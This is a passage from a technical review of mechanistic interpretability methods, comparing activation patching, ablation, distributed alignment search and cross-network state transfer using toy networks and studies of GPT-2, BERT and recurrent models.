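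The result for network 4 follows from parity. Let the base bits be a1 to a4 and the source bits be s1 to s4. After the swap, the network compares [s1 = s3] with [a2 = a4], so it answers 1 if s1 + s3 + a2 + a4 is even. The high-level model compares [s1 = s2] with [a3 = a4], so it predicts 1 if s1 + s2 + a3 + a4 is even. Since s1 and a4 appear in both sums, the two answers agree exactly when s2 + s3 + a2 + a3 is even, which is true of half the combinations. A network that always gives the same answer would score just as well. Swapping v instead of u, or both together, also gives 50%.

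We can also reverse the test by using network 4's algorithm as the high-level model, with the variables [a1 = a3] and [a2 = a4]. Swapping u then gives an IIA of 100% in network 4 and 50% in network 1. The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, but their answers can differ when a variable takes its value from another input.

IIA therefore sorts the four networks by algorithm, but only after the researcher has searched for the right group of units to swap. Swapping one unit at a time would have made network 2 look like a partial failure. A layer with n units has 2^n − 1 possible groups, which is more than a million for 20 units. The search also has to leave out the input units, because swapping a1 and a2 amounts to running a correct network on a different input and gives 100% IIA even in network 4. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* accordingly defines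 interchange interventions only on variables that are not inputs.

### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a theorem that explains much of this pattern. It concerns a network whose decision depends on whether a score s is positive or negative, where the score is a sum of contributions from separate parts:

s(x) = c0(x) + c1(x) + … + cn(x)

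Here ci(x) is the contribution of part i on input x, and c0(x) collects everything else, including any constant. Patching part i replaces ci(base) with ci(source), while ablating it replaces ci(base) with zero. Since no other term changes, the effects on the score are:

patching: ci(source) − ci(base)

ablating: −ci(base)

Patching thus changes the score by the difference between the part's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation changes it by the part's whole contribution on one of them. The two effects differ by ci(source), so they are equal only if the part contributes nothing on the source input, and neither effect bounds the other.

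Networks 1 and 3 fit this account when the second pair is held fixed. If that pair matches, network 1's score is u − 0.5 and network 3's is 0.5 − u, and a positive score gives the answer 1. When the first pair also matches, both scores are 0.5, but u contributes 1 to the score in network 1 and 0 in network 3. Swapping in a value from a differing pair lowers that contribution by 1 in both networks and reverses both answers. Setting u to zero also lowers it by 1 in network 1, but has no effect in network 3, where u is already zero.

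A part can also have a high level and no contrast, like the constant unit in the last section. Setting it to zero caused errors, but no swap could have revealed it because its value never varied. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same limit with a language model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not parts that behave identically on both, such as any that establish that the answer is a country.

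### When every patch works and no ablation does

Khemais uses the theorem to construct a case in which patching and ablation give conflicting results for every part. Three parts each contribute −0.5 on the base input and 1 on the source input, and everything else contributes a constant 0.5.

| Experiment | Contributions of the three parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base input, intact | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |
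| Source input, intact | 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| Base input, one part patched | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base input, one part ablated | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Base input, all three ablated | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Patching any one part raises the score by 1.5, which reverses the decision, but ablating it raises the score by only 0.5, which does not. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each part controls the decision, while one who only ablated single parts would conclude that none of them matters. The construction works for two or more parts, as long as the constant keeps the base score at −1.

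The decision stays the same because one part's level is too small to reverse it. The remaining parts contribute exactly what they did before, so they aren't compensating, although the results resemble self-repair.

Khemais also links this kind of redundancy to patches that overshoot, pushing the score past its value on the source input. The construction doesn't support that link, because one patch moves the score by only 1.5 of the 4.5 that separates the two inputs. In an additive model, a patch can overshoot only if the remaining terms together have a contrast in the opposite direction, so overshooting is a sign of opposition between parts rather than redundancy.

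### Assumptions and tests

The theorem assumes that the parts contribute additively, that deleting one part leaves the others' contributions unchanged, and that the decision depends on a linear function of the total. Real networks often violate the second assumption. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention head adds its output to a running total, and the same layer's MLP (a block of ordinary units) then computes its own output from that total. Deleting the head therefore changes what the MLP contributes.

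Khemais tested the theory on small four-layer transformers. Each input listed three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and one more symbol. The marker indicated whether that symbol was the key to look up or a version of the key encoded with a fixed code, which the network had to decode first. These networks satisfy the linearity assumption exactly, because their output scores are a linear function of the final running total.

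Khemais compared the two interventions in a network where a search had found one part, the first-layer MLP, that could change the answer by itself. Patching it changed the answer in 85% of cases. The median patch moved the score 1.043 times the distance between the two inputs, a slight overshoot. Khemais then edited the weights to remove the directions in which the MLP's activations differed between the two formats. The network still answered correctly on 57% of inputs in the format under test. Nearly all its errors came from reading the stand-in as if it were the key, so the edit had damaged the decoding step but not the lookup.

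This shows that a part can be sufficient under patching without being strictly necessary under ablation. But it is weak evidence for the redundancy in the construction. That redundancy requires at least two parts that can each reverse the decision, and the comparison covers only one part of one network. Ablating the part also caused errors on 43% of inputs, so the network often needed it.

Results from a different network show that an ablation's level can be misleading. Removing one attention head made the network decode symbols that needed no decoding on 93% of the inputs with plain keys, but it still answered 96% of the coded inputs correctly. When Khemais also removed the same layer's MLP, the failure reversed: the network read 97.7% of the coded symbols literally and got almost all the plain ones right. Besides removing the contrast between the formats, the larger ablation had shifted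 both scores in the same direction, by more than the margin that determined which format failed.

Khemais also tested how well the additive model predicted the answers of ablated networks. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the predictions were less accurate where the parts interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations seemed to show a clear cut-off below which the additive model could be trusted, but the cut-off did not hold across the full set. The correlation was similar (−0.90) over 15 ablations in a smaller network trained on another task. The size of the interaction therefore indicates where the theorem is less reliable, but doesn't provide a limit below which it is safe to use.

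### When contributions do not add up

If contributions are additive, swapping the base and the source reverses the sign of a patch's effect without changing its size. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far language models depart from this. They run the model on a normal prompt, insert a part's value from an altered prompt, and measure how much the output score falls. Then they run the model on the altered prompt, insert the part's normal value, and measure how much the score rises. The fall minus the rise is the interaction between that part and the rest of the model.

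Network 2 has such an interaction. Here the score is the larger of its two copies, the normal input is a matching pair, and the altered input is a differing pair. Replacing one copy's normal value with its altered value leaves the score at 1, so the fall is 0. Inserting one normal copy into the altered run raises the score from 0 to 1. The interaction is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the copy looks irrelevant in the first measurement but fully responsible in the second.

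Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-2's name task, where the altered prompts contained no repeated name. Inserting one main head's normal value into the altered run raised the margin for the correct name by 2.575, the largest rise for any of the 144 heads. Replacing the same head's value in the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Replacing their values did damage, but inserting their normal values alone into the altered run did almost nothing, because the heads that use their output lacked the other inputs they needed.

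A negative interaction doesn't always mean that two parts duplicate each other. Four of GPT-2's backup heads had negative interactions with the rest of the model. But three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name heads were intact, so their interactions must have involved other parts.

The interaction disappears if everything downstream of the part combines its inputs additively, and it is usually small when the two prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, when the altered prompt had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. An IIA computed over all combinations of base and source includes both directions, which is why the one-copy swap in network 2 scores 75% instead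 of 0% or 100%.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared swaps and zero lesions in pretrained models. For each attention layer and MLP, they measured how much each intervention changed the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, its first MLP ranked first of 24 components under swaps and ninth under zero lesions. On their scale, the swap's effect was 2.31 times the lesion's. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Inserting the first MLP's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival pushed "Yahoo" down to 95th place among the model's predictions.

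The first MLP's result is what we would expect from Khemais's theorem for a part with a large contrast and a modest level. But the additive model cannot fully explain it. When Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their normal outputs during the swap, 82% of the effect disappeared, so most of it had passed through those layers. Whether zeroing or swapping had the larger effect also depended on the task. On the name task, zeroing the first MLP did more damage than swapping it, while swapping had the larger effect in late attention layers.

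Guo and colleagues also varied the source prompt, which showed what kind of information each component carried. On their scale, swapping the first MLP had an effect of 0.214 when the source differed in both its subject and the relation it asked about, such as citizenship. The effect fell to 0.081 when the source asked about the same relation, but only to 0.172 when it had the same subject. A late attention layer showed the opposite pattern, and its effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. A zero lesion cannot separate these cases because it has no source to vary. However, Guo and colleagues measured only how much each swap disturbed the answer, and did not test whether the new answer matched a particular algorithm's prediction.

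## Which changes of wiring leave the verdict unchanged?

Networks 1, 2 and 3 passed the interchange test and network 4 failed, so only some differences between networks change the verdict. Which differences do so depends mainly on the class of alignment maps the researcher allows, and most of this dependence follows directly from the definitions.

### Two meanings of implementation invariance

The phrase "implementation invariance" comes from research on attribution methods, which divide the credit for a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two such networks. They argue that attribution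 is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs. Training can then end at either of two settings that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which.

Gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the slopes of successive steps combine into the slope of the whole function, however a network divides that function into steps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use finite differences instead, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for these in general. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes a method that violates the axiom more plainly. It infers interactions between features from a network's first layer, although two networks with very different first layers can compute the same function. SHAP, which assigns Shapley values to input features,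 satisfies the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

A test of mechanism has to violate this axiom, because a test that satisfied it could depend only on a network's inputs and outputs. Networks 1 and 4 compute the same function of four bits, so such a test would give the same verdict on whether each computes B1, and it would be wrong about one of them.

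A test of mechanism needs a weaker property, which is that it gives the same verdict for all networks that carry out the same algorithm. But this requires a criterion for when two networks do so, and causal abstraction provides one only relative to a class of alignment maps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accordingly define a network as implementing an algorithm if some alignment in a chosen class makes the algorithm a faithful description of the network. The weaker property is therefore close to circular on its own, since the networks that share an algorithm are the ones that pass. It is more informative to take a particular change of wiring and work out whether it can alter the verdict.

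### Recoding a layer

Let h be the state of one layer, and let D(h) be the output that the later layers compute from it. We can recode the layer by choosing an invertible function g, making the layer hold g(h) instead of h, and changing the later weights so that they first undo g. The later layers then compute D(g⁻¹(k)) from a state k, so the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input.

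Suppose that φ is an alignment map for the old network. For the new network, use

φ′ = φ ∘ g⁻¹

which undoes the recoding and then applies φ. An interchange through these maps goes as follows.

1. On any input, φ′(g(h)) = φ(g⁻¹(g(h))) = φ(h), so the two networks have the same coordinates.
2. Copying B1's coordinates from source to base therefore produces the same mixed vector m in both.
3. Transforming m back gives the state φ⁻¹(m) in the old network and g(φ⁻¹(m)) in the new one.
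4. The new network's later weights undo g, so both networks continue from φ⁻¹(m) and give the same output.

The two maps thus have the same IIA for any high-level model. In practice, though, the researcher asks whether some map in an allowed class V works. If one works for the old network, one also works for the new network, provided that φ ∘ g⁻¹ belongs to V whenever φ does. The converse holds if φ ∘ g belongs to V whenever φ does. If V is closed under both compositions, the recoding cannot change the verdict.

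Closure is sufficient but not necessary, because a different map in V may happen to work. If V includes the identity map, closure requires g⁻¹ itself to be in V, so the guarantee covers only recodings that the search can reverse. This requirement can be relaxed because a swap copies all of a variable's coordinates together. Changing coordinates within that variable's group therefore makes no difference, and φ ∘ g⁻¹ only has to match a member of V up to such changes.

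This derivation relies on two general facts that Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction*: an invertible recoding of a causal model is an exact transformation, and exact transformations compose. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) divide the units into fixed groups, one for each high-level variable, and use the same substitution to determine which recodings preserve every constructive abstraction built on those groups. Such a recoding can make any invertible change within each group, followed by any reordering of the units whose possible values match. Every other recoding breaks at least one abstraction.

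In their example of a break, two binary units, x1 and x2, each hold one high-level variable. The recoding replaces x1 with a unit that is 1 only when x1 and x2 differ, and leaves x2 unchanged. Setting the old x1 to 0 now means copying the second unit's current value into the first, which no longer sets a unit to a constant. Recovering x1 requires both units and recovering x2 requires the second, so the two variables no longer have separate groups of units.

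Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between separately trained networks, estimating g from data. They trained one reference autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) and ten others on synthetic data, and kept the four that reconstructed the data well. They then changed one concept in the reference network and transferred the edit through maps fitted between corresponding groups. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network. The conditions were favourable because the networks' architecture matched the process that generated the data.

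### Units, rotations and unequal scales

If the researcher aligns whole units with variables, reordering the units doesn't affect the verdict because it only changes their labels. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect it either, because the change stays within that unit. ReLU layers always permit this rescaling, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect.

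Rotation mixes units, and whole-unit alignment does not survive it. Take network 1, in which u and v hold B1 and B2, and replace them with two units that have no ReLU:

h = (B1 + B2, B1 − B2)

The network answers 1 if the second unit is zero, as before. This recoding is a rotation combined with a reflection and a uniform stretch. Swapping the first unit now has no effect on the answer, while swapping the second unit or both gives the source's answer. Each of these three swaps has an IIA of 50% for B1, so the network now fails the whole-unit test that it passed before the recoding.

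DAS handles this case. Its maps are orthogonal matrices, which include rotations, reflections and reorderings, and composing two orthogonal matrices gives another orthogonal matrix. The sum and difference of the two units, each divided by √2, are proportional to B1 and B2. Swapping the first of these coordinates gives an IIA of 100%.

Now double the second unit and halve its outgoing weights:

k = (B1 + B2, 2(B1 − B2)) = B1·(1, 2) + B2·(1, −2)

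The network's behaviour hasn't changed, but DAS can no longer swap B1 exactly. With one coordinate per variable, DAS takes the difference between the source and base states, projects it perpendicularly onto a line, and adds the result to the base state. To replace B1 and leave B2 alone, the projection must keep all of (1, 2) and remove all of (1, −2). The line would therefore have to run along (1, 2) and be perpendicular to (1, −2), but the inner product of these directions is 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3, not 0. Before the doubling, it was 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Projecting onto the whole plane doesn't help, because that replaces B2 as well.

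The table gives the value of B1 − B2 that the later layers receive, first after an ideal swap of B1 and then after a projection onto the diagonal line through (1, 1). The remaining combinations repeat these values or reverse their signs.

| Base (B1, B2) | Source (B1, B2) | Ideal swap | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
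| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the network answers 1 only when the difference is exactly zero, its answers are wrong in the two rows with 0.25. Doubling one unit has therefore lowered the IIA from 100% to 75%, and no other line does better.

But suppose the network answers 1 whenever the difference is smaller than 0.4 in size. It still solves the task, because without an intervention the difference is always −1, 0 or 1. The network now treats 0.25 as zero, so the IIA is 100%. The swapped states are still wrong. In the fourth row, the projection leaves the layer at (1, −1), a state that no input produces, instead of (1, −2). This error doesn't change the yes-or-no output, so a perfect IIA does not show that the swap was exact. But if the second unit is tripled instead of doubled, no line gives an IIA of 100% at any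 tolerance.

Unequal scaling causes this problem only when units mix variables. If B1 and B2 each have their own unit, their directions stay perpendicular however much either unit is scaled. But researchers use DAS because units mix variables. A ReLU layer also can't undergo most rotations, because its units are never negative. So when DAS is applied to activations taken after ReLU, it is sensitive to unequal scaling, which is always possible in that layer, while the rotations that don't affect it are mostly impossible there.

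The remedy is to drop the requirement that the coordinates be perpendicular. The linear formulas B1 = k1/2 + k2/4 and B2 = k1/2 − k2/4 recover both variables, and a swap through them is exact. No smaller class of maps will do in general, if the test has to tolerate both rotation and unequal rescaling. By the singular value decomposition, we can write any invertible matrix A as

A = U Σ Wᵀ

where U and W are orthogonal and Σ multiplies each coordinate by a positive number. A recoding by A is therefore an orthogonal recoding, a rescaling and another orthogonal recoding in succession. If V is closed under both kinds, it is closed under every invertible linear recoding, and if it also contains the map that does nothing, it contains all invertible linear maps.

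### Changes that are not recodings

Some changes of wiring alter the number of units or the layer where a computation happens, so no invertible function connects the old layer to the new one. The verdict then depends on how the researcher is allowed to group units, as well as on the maps. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment consists of ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of each group. These operations accommodate many such changes.

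Inert units are the easiest case, because the alignment doesn't have to include them. The cancelling units e and f produced a perfect double dissociation under lesions, but they don't affect the interchange test. If we leave them unassigned, they keep cancelling during the swap, and the IIA for B1 stays at 100%.

Duplicated units, like the two copies in network 2, have to be merged. DAS needs only one coordinate for them, (u + u′)/√2, because the copies always change together.

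A change of depth moves the variable to another layer, but the definition of alignment does not require a particular layer. Network 1 holds B1 in h1 and h2, and again one layer later in u, and a swap in either place gives 100%. However, a researcher who always tests the second layer could get different verdicts for two networks that differ only in the depth at which they compute B1.

A different order of computation is harder to classify. Consider a network that works through the bits in sequence:

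B1 = [a1 = a2], then E = [B1 = a3], then C = [E = a4]

A network whose first hidden layer holds B1 and copies of a3 and a4 can get all sixteen inputs right without a unit for B2. Swapping B1 gives an IIA of 100%. For B2, swapping any single hidden unit gives 50%, but swapping the copies of a3 and a4 together gives 100%, because only whether they are equal affects the final answer. The high-level model with both B1 and B2 is therefore a constructive abstraction of a network that never computes B2 as a separate quantity. A researcher would accept that high-level model if they allowed two units per variable but reject it if they allowed only one.

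### What a broader class costs

Adding maps to V can turn a failure into a pass but cannot do the reverse. Each added map makes the test less sensitive to wiring, but also less able to distinguish between algorithms.

| Maps allowed | Recodings that cannot change the verdict | A recoding that can |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole units) | Reordering, rescaling | Rotation |
| Orthogonal | Reordering, rotation | Unequal rescaling |
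| Invertible linear | All invertible linear recodings | (B1, B2) to (B1, C) |
| Any invertible | All | None |

The recoding in the third row comes from a circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues. One internal variable, D1, equals B1. The other, D2, computes the correct answer directly from all four bits. The output copies D2, so D1 has no influence on it. No linear map can make this circuit pass the interchange test for B1. A linear swap adds the same amount to the layer whenever source and base differ by the same amount, but here the same difference would have to turn D2 from 1 to 0 on one base input and from 0 to 1 on another.

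A nonlinear map succeeds because B2 equals [D1 = D2], so the pair (D1, D2) determines both B1 and B2. The map decodes B2, the researcher swaps B1, and the map's inverse writes [B1 = B2] into D2. The circuit then copies the predicted answer to its output. The alignment map therefore makes the comparison that the algorithm is supposed to explain, and the circuit passes the test without ever using the variable being tested.

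Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm relative to a class that contains such maps. They think the intuition that it doesn't really implement it is about what makes a good explanation. The complicated map is good enough if the aim is only to control the circuit's answers to these sixteen inputs. For predicting behaviour on new inputs, the variables should be encoded in a form the system itself uses, which is one argument for preferring linear maps.

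Even unrestricted maps, the broadest class, cannot recover B1 from network 4's hidden layers. Those layers encode only whether a1 equals a3, whether a2 equals a4, and the direction of any difference. The inputs 0,0,0,0 and 0,1,0,1 therefore produce identical hidden states, although B1 is 1 for one and 0 for the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that when layers keep every input distinct, and a few further assumptions hold, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm for its task.

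Sutter and colleagues also compared alignment maps on trained networks. The networks had three hidden layers and were over 99% accurate on the same/different task, with four-number vectors in place of bits. Whole-unit alignments generally scored lowest. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for the model with both equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables were harder to separate there. With flexible nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so a researcher who used only those maps would have missed where the encoding changed.

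A comparison that allows for linear recodings can still tell algorithms apart, at least in small networks. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Without using swaps, they measured how well a linear map could turn one network's internal states into another's, then scored whether networks with different algorithms were as similar as networks with the same one. The measure clearly distinguished sorting from counting but was less decisive between different ways of sorting. On a scale from 0 (clearly distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable), the sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 against the counting algorithms and 0.43 among themselves.

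## Do separately trained networks pass the same test?

Most of the networks so far were wired by hand. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same task can produce networks that differ in many ways. Only experiments can show whether both match the same high-level model.

### The first tests with learned rotations

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS and tested it on the same/different task, with a random vector in place of each bit. Their ReLU networks, which had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, solved the task perfectly, even for vectors that were not in the training data. They then tested three high-level models that also solve the task. The first computes both equalities, B1 and B2. The second computes only B1 and does the rest in the final step, and the third only stores the first input. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer.

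| High-level model | Learned rotation | Whole units closest to that rotation | Best whole units found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| First input only | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

No group of whole units gave a good alignment, but a rotation gave a perfect one. The best score for both equalities fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. The last row shows that a rotation could not align these networks with every algorithm that solves the task.

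Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the part carrying B1 stored the two inputs side by side. They learned a second rotation within that part to find the identity of the first input, and scored no better than 0.51. The part therefore seems to hold the relation between the inputs rather than the inputs themselves.

Their second task gave a different result. They took BERT, an early transformer language model, and trained it to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The high-level model has one variable for the presence of a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the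 closest whole units. (The paper also lists scores for a search over whole units, but they repeat the same/different scores digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

In BERT, unlike in the same/different network, the part that seemed to carry the relation between the words did split into two, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Both networks had perfect scores, but only the same/different network had evidently computed the relation by the layer tested.

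These experiments give little evidence about how often a trained network passes. Geiger and colleagues used one frozen network per setting. They ran DAS from three random starting points, reported the best run, and measured IIA on the data used to learn the rotation. Sutter and colleagues later tested an algorithm for the name task on five versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed. Four of them matched the algorithm perfectly, but the test used nonlinear maps, which can also make very different algorithms pass.

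### One counting program in three architectures

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) makes a broader comparison. Its networks read a row of up to twenty items and a trigger symbol, then had to produce as many responses as there were items and stop. The simplest program for this has one counter, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and a second variable for the current phase. Another program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

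Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and kept only those with over 99% accuracy. Two of the architectures, the GRU and the LSTM, are recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and carry everything they need forward in a single state. The third, a small transformer, can look back at all earlier symbols at every step. Items and responses had different symbols in one version of the task and shared one in another. The table gives the recurrent networks' average IIA for the single counter and for the item counter of the two-counter program.

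| Networks | One counter, rotation | Two counters, rotation | One counter, linear map | Two counters, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different symbols | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GRU, shared symbol | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, different symbols | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, shared symbol | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With rotations, the one-counter program fits both architectures when the symbols differ, and the two-counter program doesn't. Sharing a symbol lowers the GRU's score to 0.37 but hardly affects the LSTM's. Linear maps remove this difference, as expected from the last section's argument about perpendicular directions, but they also let both programs pass. Grant and colleagues suggest that both pass because the single counter equals the difference between the other two. They therefore conclude only that a linear map can recover a separate counter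 from the shared-symbol GRU and control the network through it, not that the GRU itself has one.

Even with linear maps, some programs scored lower than others. A third program, which advances towards a fixed endpoint in steps whose size depends on the number of items, scored only 0.72 and 0.89 on the two versions in the GRUs tested.

Wider GRUs also tended to score higher under rotations, even though narrower ones could solve the task. Grant and colleagues speculate that two variables are more likely to have perpendicular directions when there are more dimensions. If so, a small network can score lower than a large one that runs the same program because it codes the variables differently.

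The transformers scored only 0.11 to 0.13 for the single counter, and here the failure does reflect a different algorithm. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire state at one position, after its first layer, with the state from another sequence, its later output was unaffected in 96% of cases. The state evidently held no running count that the later steps needed. These transformers instead recompute the total at every step from all the earlier symbols. A program that adds up +1 for each item and −1 for each response scored 0.80. It scored 0.94 in transformers trained with blank symbols scattered among the items so that position no longer revealed the count.

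Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs another attention layer for each update to a running total. A two-layer transformer therefore couldn't have kept a running total over twenty items the way the recurrent networks did, however long it trained.

### Swapping states between two networks

Two networks that pass the same test may still code the variable differently. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares the codes directly by taking the source value from one network and inserting it into the other. Grant learns a rotation and a scale for each network, copies the chosen coordinates across, and checks whether the receiving network behaves as expected. He runs this test in both directions and within each network, and reports the score of the worst direction.

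The small networks from earlier sections show why the maps are needed. When the first pair matches, u is 1 in network 1 but 0 in network 3. If we copy u unchanged from network 3 into network 1, the answer is wrong for all 256 combinations of base and source. If we copy 1 − u instead, the answer is right for all 256. No such map works from network 4, because its hidden layers do not determine whether the first pair matches.

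When a researcher copies both u and v from network 4 into network 1, however, network 1 compares them and gives the correct answer for the source input every time. The transfer works equally well in reverse. Copying every variable that matters for the behaviour can therefore succeed even when the two networks use different algorithms. To find the difference, the researcher has to copy one variable and leave the others in place.

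In many comparisons, Grant transfers all the relevant activity at once. This is a harder test in a recurrent network than in the example, because the receiving network has to keep updating the transferred state as new symbols arrive. GRUs that differed only in their random seed passed this test on the counting task. Transfers between the hidden states of GRUs and transformers worked poorly, as expected from their different algorithms. RSA and CKA, two standard measures based on correlations between activations, gave higher similarity scores than the poor transfers would suggest.

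Grant also transferred only the number variable between GRUs trained on different tasks, such as giving as many responses as there were items or rounding that number to a multiple of three. DAS found a number variable in each network, but its values transferred less well between tasks than each network's own DAS score would allow. So networks that matched the same high-level variable did not necessarily encode it in interchangeable ways, even after a rotation.

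An older technique, model stitching, learns a one-way map from the first network's state to the second's and replaces the entire second state with the result. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that success in one direction can hide functional differences in the other. In Grant's experiments, stitching between GRUs was nearly perfect with a two-dimensional map, while two-way swaps needed about four dimensions. A stitch only has to produce one workable state for each behaviour, and it can use information that the first network ignores.

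Grant also applied the method to a language model, using versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to be either toxic or non-toxic, with three seeds of each. States transferred better between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. Transfer between non-toxic models was not significantly better than transfer between mixed pairs, so the scores can't simply be used to sort the models into two groups.

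### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All these tests except whole-state transfers require a researcher to propose a variable first. Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation when nobody knows what that interpretation is. They use "interpretation" to mean a high-level model at a chosen level of detail. If researchers could establish that a small network and a large one share an interpretation, they could study the small one and apply the findings to the large one.

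Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they correctly describe the same networks. Testing a single network can't establish equivalence, because a network may have several correct interpretations, but a single counterexample can refute it. Network 1 implements the algorithm that compares a1 with a2 but not the one that compares a1 with a3, so the two algorithms are not equivalent, even though they give the same sixteen answers.

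Sun and Toneva turn the principle into a distance between two interpretations. For each implementation of one interpretation, they find the distance to the closest implementation of the other. They then do the same in reverse and take the largest of these distances, which is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. Nobody can list every implementation, so the practical algorithm uses samples. Given networks h1 and h2, one round goes as follows.

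1. Make a variant of h1 by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Run h1, its variant and h2 on the same inputs, and record their internal states.
3. Measure how well linear maps turn h1's states into the variant's and back, and do the same for h1 and h2.
4. Score 1 if h1 is at least as close to its variant as to h2, and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat with the two networks' roles exchanged, and add the two scores.

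After n rounds with a total score of s, the result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks have the same interpretation, h1's variant should have no systematic advantage over h2. Each comparison is then like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity are both close to 1. If the interpretations differ enough, each network is always closer to its own variant, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

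One weakness of the formula is that the two comparisons can offset each other. Suppose h1's variants are almost identical to h1, while h2's variants are so unlike one another that h2 is closer to h1 than to any of them. The first comparison then always scores 1 and the second always scores 0. Their sum is 1 in every round, so the congruity is perfect even though neither comparison was ever close.

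#### Six programs with known answers

Sun and Toneva tested the method on the six permutation programs from the last section. One sorting program sorts the list and checks that neighbours all differ by the same amount. Another sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the two counting programs replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote the programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations in a transformer, and compiled each one into a transformer.

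They then trained 100 networks for each program, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program had high congruity despite these differences in size. The scores in the last section, 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting, are average congruities. If networks were usually closer to their own variant, as expected, a score of 0.43 means this happened about 79% of the time, and 0.01 means over 99% of the time.

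This makes congruity look more like a graded measure than a yes-or-no test, since programs that share a sorting step count as partly alike. It also suggests that a linear map can relate the states of networks that differ greatly in size and weights. But Sun and Toneva trained these networks with interchange interventions, rewarding each one for responding to swaps as the compiled transformer did. The experiment therefore shows that networks trained to pass the same interchange test resemble one another internally, but not how often networks trained only on the task would pass it.

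#### GPT-2 and Pythia

For ordinarily trained networks, Sun and Toneva used existing language models and the name task. Earlier researchers had identified by hand the attention heads that perform this task. They found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different but consistent one across sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The compared models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

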